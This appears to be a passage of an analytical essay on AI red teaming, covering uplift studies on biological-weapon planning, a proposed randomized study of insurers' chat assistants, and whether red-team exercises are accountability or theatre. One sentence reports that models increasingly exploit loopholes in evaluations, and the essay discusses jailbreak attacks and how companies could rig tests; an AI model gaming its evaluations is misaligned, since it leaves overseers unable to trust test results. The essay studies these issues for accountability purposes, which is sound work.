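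Individual cases make it plausible that testing prevents harm. Testers noticed that GPT-4o sometimes imitated users' voices, and OpenAI built safeguards that presumably made this happen to fewer people. But nobody knows how many people the fault would have harmed, or whether users would have reported it within a week and prompted the same fix.

Comparing companies would not show whether red teaming makes systems safer, because careful developers test more. If ten health insurers tested their chat assistants thoroughly and ten hardly tested theirs, members of the first ten might have fewer treatments wrongly cancelled. But the careful insurers would probably also write clearer policies and answer complaints sooner, so the testing may have made no difference. Such a comparison could also understate the benefit of testing. A company that knows its product is dangerous has more reason to test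 it, so the most heavily tested products might be involved in the most incidents.

Many incidents also go unreported. A member who cancels a scan because the assistant misread her plan may never learn of the mistake. An insurer that looks for such cases will find more of them, and may appear more dangerous than one that does not. On deliberate misuse, Bengio and colleagues report that AI-generated material for scams, blackmail and sexual abuse is well documented, but that there is only limited systematic data on how common and severe such harm is.

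Systems and tests also change while incidents accumulate. A developer may replace a model several times in a year and alter its filters between releases, so a fall in complaints could have many causes. Bengio and colleagues add that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models now exploit loopholes in evaluations more often. Even a sound study of red teaming in 2023 may therefore not reflect what the practice achieves now.

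For the most serious harms, there may be no incidents to count. If no one uses a chatbot to make a biological weapon this year, the count will be zero for both well-tested and badly tested chatbots.

### What a harmful answer adds to a web search

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, object that red-team exercises end "as soon as harmful content appears". Testers do not find out whether anyone could use the content, and they rarely report what a determined person could have done with an ordinary web search. For example, if a red team gets a chatbot to explain which household cleaners give off poisonous gas when mixed, the testers record a failure and move on, although the same information is printed on the bottles.

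Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring "harmful capability uplift". One group of people does a task with the usual tools, including a search engine, and another does it with the same tools plus the AI model. Uplift is the second group's performance divided by the first's, so a ratio of 1 means the model added nothing. In a third condition the model works alone, which shows whether the people contributed anything. If some people can do the task with the model but nobody can without it, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues think such a result deserves the closest scrutiny.

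Nine earlier evaluations of roughly this kind provide only thin evidence. Four did not state how many people took part, and only one released its data. The ratio was 0.94 in a study of 15 teams planning biological attacks and 1.15 in an OpenAI study of 100 people. Neither differed significantly from 1, but studies with groups that small could easily miss a real effect. Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported a significant ratio of 2.1 for drafting plans to acquire biological weapons. A later Anthropic card reported a ratio of 1.5 for the same model on that kind of task, which was not significant. Claude Opus 4 had a significant ratio of 2.5.

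In a similar comparison, the UK AI Security Institute asked people without a scientific background to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions, compared with those who had only the internet. The share of people who succeeded rose by a smaller factor, which depends on how many succeeded with only the internet. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, the figure for the AI group would be about 54 per cent. If 1 per cent had, it would be about 4.5 per cent. The result is more informative about risk than a list of forbidden answers, although it does not show that people could carry out the instructions they wrote.

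The attack itself can also make an answer less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 under two attacks of the kind that had exposed weaknesses in the older filters. Its score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74 per cent to 49 per cent under one attack and to 32 per cent under the other. Anthropic partly allows for this when it tests its filters, because it counts an attack as successful only if the answers are reasonably detailed. But it compares the answers with those of an unguarded model, so the tests do not measure how much the answers add to what an attacker could have found in a library.

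Red teaming that stops at the first harmful answer can make a model look safer than it is, as well as more dangerous. A person planning a crime might ask a chatbot thirty innocent questions over a week, about timetables, suppliers and how to organise a budget. A red team might judge every answer harmless, even if the plan would have failed without those answers.

The criticism has limits. Comparing a model with a web search is useful when the worry is that the model will help somebody do something dangerous. The comparison is irrelevant when a chatbot insults a teenager or tells a mother about her daughter's psychiatrist, because the answer itself does the harm. For the insurer's wrong answers about coverage, the ordinary alternative is its call centre. If the staff misread one plan in 50, an assistant that misreads one in 200 is an improvement, and no number of successful attacks on the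 assistant would show this.

### A study that could settle the question

Suppose 24 health insurers are about to launch assistants that use the same underlying model. Each insurer runs the tests it had already planned. A lottery then divides the insurers into six groups of four, and each month one more group goes through a full red-team exercise and fixes the problems the testers find. Researchers collect data for a month before the first exercise and for the six months that follow. By the end, every insurer has had the exercise, and half of the monthly results come from assistants that had not yet had it.

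The lottery prevents the most careful insurers from going first. To deal with under-reporting, people independent of the insurers would examine a random sample of conversations from all 24 assistants each month, with members' consent and without knowing which insurers had been through the exercise. If the developer updated the underlying model in the fourth month, the update would reach every insurer at once, and its separate effect could be measured at the insurers still waiting their turn.

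The researchers would have to choose the outcomes before they began. Otherwise they could measure twenty things and report the one that improved. The main outcome might be the share of coverage questions that led a member to delay or give up treatment because of a wrong answer. The researchers would confirm this by telephoning members two months later. They might also count disclosures of private information. They would not use the number of successful attacks as an outcome, because the purpose is to learn whether that number is related to harm.

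Such a study would have to be large. If one question in 1,000 ended in delayed or abandoned treatment, and red teaming halved that rate, the researchers would need about 47,000 conversations from before the exercises and 47,000 from after to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a 95 per cent chance for safety research, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. That would take about 78,000 conversations from each period. The study would need even more than this, because conversations with the same assistant tend to go wrong in the same ways. But 24 insurers could supply 156,000 conversations over seven months if each contributed about 930 a month.

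An insurer that received a list of faults and repaired none of them should still count as having had the exercise. This may seem unfair to the red team, but it would let the study measure what a law requiring such testing would achieve, because a law can make a company undergo testing much more easily than it can make the company care about the results.

The result could be misleading in several ways. If the testers found a fault in the shared model and the developer repaired it for everybody, the waiting insurers would benefit too, and red teaming would look less effective than it was. The same would happen if reviewers found a dangerous error in an untested assistant, because they would have to warn the insurer immediately. Insurers that volunteered for a lottery might also be unusually conscientious. A regulator could avoid this last problem by running the study while phasing in an industry-wide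 testing requirement, and choosing by lottery which insurers had to comply first.

The same design would not work for biological weapons or other disasters so rare that every group would probably record none. The closest substitute is to compare what people can do with and without a model, using harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that success at a harmless task does not always predict success at the dangerous one. They want government AI safety institutes to keep a secure register where researchers would file plans for these experiments in advance.

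## Judging whether an exercise is substantive or for show

A company can run a red-team exercise mainly so that it can say it did. Critics have long suspected AI developers of this, but their complaints differ. Some think the tests reassure people without making them much safer. Others accept that the tests find real faults, but object that governments are relying on them instead of passing laws and consulting the public. Researchers who study auditing also suspect that checking can become a ritual that organisations perform because everybody expects it. A developer may be able to answer one of these complaints well but not another.

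### Reassurance without safety

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) asked in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* whether red teaming was security theatre. They examined six publicly documented exercises, including the DEF CON event and tests of GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. They also read 104 research papers and the comments that companies, campaigners and private citizens sent to the National Institute of Standards and Technology about its planned guidance.

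All six exercises exposed harmful behaviour, and none ended in a decision to withhold the model. The organisers of only three published examples of that behaviour. Nobody published the full cost, and developers were often vague about what they had fixed. Feffer and colleagues warn that red teaming could become an "approval-stamping process", in which a company announces that it has tested a model but leaves out what the testers found. They also suggest that nobody stops releases because a company's own testers have conflicting interests and may never recommend stopping one, while outside testers who would recommend it often have no power to insist.

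Six cases is a small sample, and the researchers found them by searching published reports and news stories. A company that drops a model after testing it has little reason to publish a report, so the search probably missed any such cases. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a developer can drop a model. Two of the six exercises also lasted six or seven months, which is a long time for an exercise done only for show. The complaint about missing details is harder to dismiss, because the organisers chose what to leave out.

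Feffer and colleagues found that developers' public responses to papers about attacks were muted, and that most of the flaws the papers reported persisted. In a rare exception, OpenAI made ChatGPT less likely to disclose its training data, but only after researchers had published their attack, which they did 90 days after first warning the company. Hired testers may not learn whether their findings led to changes either. One told Singh and colleagues that they did not know whether the developer had changed its filters or its content policy. Another practitioner called the exercises "kind of a waste of time" when a developer has no process for acting on the results.

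The choice of targets may also favour display. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with what Feffer and colleagues call dissentive risks, such as hate speech, where people disagree about what counts as harm. Only 19 dealt solely with risks that they think everybody would condemn, such as leaking private information. Fourteen covered both kinds and two covered neither. Disputed harms make good demonstrations. A practitioner told Singh and colleagues that red teaming gets so much attention because anyone can see that a picture is shocking, while explaining why the model produced it is very hard. Testing for disputed harms may still be worthwhile, since Feffer and colleagues count instructions for building a bomb among them, and many people would want a red team to look for those.

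### Tests in place of laws

In a 2023 policy brief for Data & Society, a research institute that had sent observers to the DEF CON exercise, Friedler and colleagues write that red teaming does not address the "structural gap in regulating the technology in the public interest". This objection would apply even to an exercise that found many faults and led to all of them being fixed. For example, a bank could use a model that had passed every test to decide who gets a loan, even though applicants had never agreed to this and could not challenge the decision.

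They also think red teaming suits some questions much better than others. Testers can agree that a chatbot has revealed a credit card number, but they will argue about whether its answers are fair. A government that relies mainly on red teaming will therefore learn most about the questions that are easiest to settle.

Singh and colleagues reached a similar view in 2025. They point out that an auditor can give formal assurance that a company has complied with a law, whereas red teaming is "not a formal accountability mechanism". A student who had taken part at DEF CON told them that such events make companies look good while the companies are "just harvesting data". An expert who had helped to organise a public exercise thought that people don't want to be involved in the details of design and "just want to be protected". That is surely true of most people. They don't want to help design aircraft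 either, and as passengers they have a regulator to act for them. Friedler and colleagues are complaining that users of AI have no such regulator.

Some of the comments that Feffer and colleagues read support this complaint. Google wanted the guidance to require or recommend outside red teamers only "where necessary and technologically feasible", and did not explain how anyone would judge feasibility. Intel preferred to start with technical experts and professional red teamers and add specialists from other fields as needed. Civil society groups mostly wanted outsiders involved from the start. Companies may sincerely worry about cost and security, but a company that accepts red teaming and resists outsiders is asking to supervise itself. Many people in the field disagree. Feffer and colleagues cite a survey in which 98 per cent of respondents thought leading laboratories should commission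 external red teams before deploying powerful models.

Whether red teaming has replaced regulation depends on the jurisdiction. In the United States, companies continued their voluntary tests after the order that had entitled the government to see results ended. In the European Union, the law requires adversarial testing.

### Checking as a ritual

In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, described an explosion of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s. Audits had spread beyond company accounts to medicine, teaching, technology and the environment. Power argued that people expected more of audits than audits could deliver, that the assurance audits gave was open to question, and that they had unwelcome side effects on the organisations under inspection.

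Power did not define auditing tightly, because he cared less about what auditors did than about how people used the idea. The term "red teaming" has spread with a similarly loose meaning, covering both hunting for flaws in software and checking comments for keywords. Google told the US standards agency that people often use the term as a "catch-all".

A test can become a ritual without anyone being deceptive. A company runs the test because its customers and regulators expect one, the testers work through the usual list, and the regulator is satisfied because it has received a report. The people involved may believe that they have made the product safer. Calling a test a ritual therefore differs from calling it security theatre, which usually implies that somebody knows the exercise is for show. A ritual test resembles the kind of decoupling in which everyone follows a policy that fails to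 address the harm.

The comparison with auditing is imperfect, because an audit can end in a pass, while a red team is supposed to find problems. James Anderson, writing about computer security in 1972 and quoted by Singh and colleagues, said that a tiger team that fails to break in has provided "no basis for asserting that a system is secure". He added that no tiger team he knew of had yet failed, so the exercises were hardly for show. An outsider might therefore be suspicious when a company's red team stops finding anything embarrassing, though the company's systems may also have improved.

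In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) discusses three weaknesses that critics found in his audit society thesis. It concentrated on the United Kingdom, it did not explain how the effects of auditing persist and change, and it tended to select cases in which the effect had already appeared. Such cases can show that checking sometimes becomes a ritual, but not how often. Critics of red teaming risk the same selection bias when they collect embarrassing examples.

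Power did not want to abolish auditing either. When his pamphlet on the subject appeared, he wrote in The Independent that the public sector and business tend towards fraud and waste without strict external oversight. He objected to a narrow idea of audit that had come "to displace other kinds of accountability", especially public, local and face-to-face kinds. Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, goes further, arguing that auditing may enhance an organisation's values as well as subvert them. His work is therefore a reason to check whether red teaming displaces other kinds of accountability, but it gives little support for stopping red teaming.

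### What the replies answer

Defenders of red teaming can say that **finding flaws is useful even if nobody is held accountable for them**. Feffer and colleagues themselves report that, in every exercise they examined, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, and they accept that companies may be using it effectively in private. This is a good answer to the charge of empty reassurance, provided that somebody repairs the flaws. It also counts against the charge of ritual, because people who were not really looking for flaws would be unlikely to find much that was new. It does not answer Friedler and colleagues' objection, because a user protected by a private repair still has no say in how companies use the model.

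Another reply is that **a public display can bind a company later**. According to Gillespie and colleagues, Google made a short documentary about its red team that had more than a million views by 2025. The film is advertising, but a company that boasts of its testing gives journalists and customers something to quote when a product fails. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues that fear that people will find faults in the first week after a launch drives a lot of investment in testing beforehand. OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o episode may have contributed to its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, though nobody outside the company can show that it did.

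This reply weakens the charge of empty reassurance, because something a company starts doing for show can become an obligation. It also partly answers the fear that tests will replace laws, since legislators sometimes build on what companies already do, as California did with their safety frameworks. The reply fails when the display is vague, as with a documentary, because there is no clear commitment to hold the company to. Gillespie and colleagues also suspect that American politics may now discourage companies from making a public show of responsibility. If they are right, even a self-serving show has some value, because outsiders would know even less without it.

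Companies can also argue that secrecy is sometimes justified. Singh and colleagues accept that publishing a flaw can help attackers, and that compulsory disclosure might lead companies to test less often or choose tests that are easy to pass. Critics who call red teaming theatre therefore cannot assume that a company which publishes little has done little. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that they could judge only what organisations had disclosed. But these reasons for secrecy do not answer the demand for regulation, because a regulator can read a report in private.

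Secrecy can also undermine the test itself, because a confidentiality agreement meant to protect the company can keep it from learning about faults in its product. Hired testers told Singh and colleagues that they often decided not to mention a safety problem to the company, because once they had discussed it, the agreement might prevent them from writing about it in public.

Finally, **developers themselves say that red teaming is only one method**. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who worked on Microsoft's red team, acknowledge "a healthy dose of skepticism" about how well current efforts work. Majumdar and colleagues call red teaming "only a small part of a more complete set of tools". These statements answer the charge that these practitioners present red teaming as a cure-all, though a company's marketing may claim more than its engineers do. They would answer the charge that red teaming replaces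 regulation only if people outside the company controlled some of the other tools. A developer that runs its own red team, benchmarks and monitoring is still accountable to nobody.

One of Singh and colleagues' interviewees avoids this problem. She assesses how technology affects human rights and attacks systems to gather evidence for those assessments, so her red teaming supports another kind of scrutiny instead of displacing it.

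### Signs that an outsider can look for

The criticisms and the replies are about red teaming in general, but a reader usually wants to know about one exercise. Bovens's definition of accountability helps because it has separate parts, and each should leave evidence an outsider can look for.

| Sign | What an outsider could observe | Part of Bovens's definition |
|---|---|---|
| A named decision-maker | The name and post of the person who approved the release, with evidence that they could have refused | The actor |
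| A scope fixed beforehand | A scope document dated before the first test, and a log of later changes | The duty to explain, since the company must account for any departure |
| Testers free to publish | The contract terms, or criticism that the company did not approve | The ability to question, since the forum has a second source of information |
| Failures reported with fixes | For each serious failure, a repair and retest or a reason for accepting the risk | The explanation itself |
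| A forum with power | A particular body that can demand documents and answers | The forum, and its right to question and judge |
| A consequence that has occurred | A delayed launch, a fine, a withdrawn product or a similar cost that followed a finding | Consequences |

*From Battlefield to Boardroom* (Janssen, 2026) proposes comparable signs for a different kind of red team, which attacks the assumptions behind a company's AI strategy and reports to its board. Such a team is compromised if managers can narrow the scope after commissioning the work, if they can edit the findings before the board reads them, or if the testers cannot report being refused access. Janssen works for a consultancy and has not tested the scheme in practice, but all three warnings apply equally to red teaming a model.

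The last sign in the table is stricter than Bovens's requirement, which was only that consequences be possible. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether they are. A regulator may have had the power to impose fines for ten years without being willing to use it, and one actual fine would show that it is willing. But a threat may work so well that nobody has to carry it out, so the absence of a penalty should prompt further questions and not count as a failure by itself.

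These six signs are evidence of accountability rather than of the testers' skill. A company could show all of them after hiring testers who did not know how to attack a language model.

### Three exercises compared

The table applies the signs to the 2023 DEF CON exercise, the testing OpenAI describes in its system card for GPT-6 Astra, and the tests European supervisors oversee at banks. "Unknown" means the published accounts are not enough to determine whether a sign is present.

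| Sign | DEF CON exercise | GPT-6 Astra system card | Supervised bank test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named decision-maker | Unknown who at each company had to act on the findings | Unknown; OpenAI's rules leave the decision to its "leadership" | Unknown to the public, though the supervisor can ask |
| A scope fixed beforehand | Yes: 21 challenges, which the companies helped to design | Unknown when OpenAI settled what would count as a jailbreak | Yes: the authorities validate it |
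| Testers free to publish | Yes, about their own attempts; the companies could review the organisers' report first | Partly: the card includes unwelcome findings from named testers, but the terms for four unnamed firms are unknown | Apparently not; the findings go to the supervisor |
| Failures reported with fixes | Failures yes, without company names; fixes unknown | Partly: new jailbreaks without a number, and protections still under test | Yes, to the supervisor, with a plan for repairs |
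| A forum with power | None from the event itself | Not the card's readers; the EU's AI Office has powers, but whether it has used them here is unknown | Yes: a supervisor with legal powers over the bank |
| A consequence that has occurred | Unknown | Self-imposed: stronger protections before release; any outside penalty is unknown | Unknown |

Counting the favourable entries in each column would be misleading, because some signs can make up for the lack of others. A bank's testers may have to stay silent, but this matters less when a supervisor reads their findings and can order repairs. The volunteers at DEF CON could talk to anyone, but no company had to reply. A forum with power is the hardest of the six signs to do without, because the other five mainly give it information or show that it has acted.

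The DEF CON column describes an event, the system-card column describes a company's own account of its tests, and most of the bank column describes what the law requires, whether or not every bank complies.

The last row is a particular problem for all three columns, since outsiders cannot point to any penalty that a forum imposed because of what testers found. Supervisors may have been punishing banks in private for years, but the public cannot verify this.

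Even a figure that looks settled can be doubtful. Friedler and colleagues reported more than 1,000 submissions for each of the 21 challenges at DEF CON, which implies more than 21,000 in total, but the organisers counted fewer conversations than that. Although the exercise reported its failures more openly than most, outsiders still cannot say with confidence how many failures there were.

Janssen treats missing evidence as a finding, which is sensible if the reader also considers what an honest organisation would have published. Naming the executive who approved a release does a company little harm and gives attackers no useful information, so omitting the name is fairly suspicious. But a careful company can be expected to withhold details of how an attack worked.

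### How a company could game the checklist

If regulators or customers began to use these signs, companies would learn to produce them. A company that needed a named decision-maker could name someone who approves everything. It is more useful to know whether that person has ever refused approval and, if so, what happened to them afterwards.

A company could fix its scope beforehand and still cheat, by testing in private first and then writing a scope that covers only what the model does well. It could also change the system for the test. Singh and colleagues cite examples from Micah Zenko's history of red teaming, in which organisations avoided embarrassment by tricks such as taking certain machines offline before a penetration test. An AI developer could switch off a risky feature during the exercise, or run a stricter filter than its customers will get. To detect this, an outsider would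 need to compare the version tested with the version on sale.

Testers' freedom to publish is of little value if the company invites only people who admire it. Testers who hope for another contract may also censor themselves. Janssen calls this capture and thinks rules on independence can reduce but not eliminate it. One remedy is to let the forum choose some of the testers.

Reports of failures and fixes are perhaps the easiest to inflate. A company could publish two hundred fixed cases of its model producing insults and classify the one leak of medical records as out of scope. Readers can better judge an exercise by the worst failure on the list and by whether the testers could add failures the company had not asked them to look for.

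A company can also create its own forum, pay the members and give it impressive powers in a charter that the company can amend. It can stage a consequence too, by announcing a two-week delay on safety grounds for a product that was already behind schedule. A company would find it much harder to fake a penalty that it wanted to avoid, imposed by a forum that it could not overrule.

The checklist could do harm even when nobody cheats. If outsiders treat every reported failure as a disgrace, companies will commission easier tests, as Singh and colleagues fear they would under compulsory disclosure. A forum should therefore judge a company mainly by how it responded to failures, and be wary of rewarding it for reporting few. It should also not demand penalties for their own sake, since a company that found a fault early and repaired it properly may not deserve one.

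Power's criticism of auditing also applies to the six signs. A large company could set up an office to produce them, and an inspector could tick them off each year without learning anything about the product. Janssen suggests checking a related scheme by having independent reviewers grade the same evidence separately and measuring how far they agree. That would expose vague criteria, but it would not show whether the evidence is reliable, because reviewers can agree about a file that the company prepared for them.

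A company would find it harder to prepare for an inspector who chose one serious finding from the testers' raw records and traced how the company handled it, because the company would not know in advance which finding she would choose. She would ask the tester what happened, ask the engineer what changed, try the attack again on the product now on sale, and ask the executive why the release went ahead. This is close to the face-to-face accountability that Power wanted more of. It takes days of skilled work and covers only one finding.
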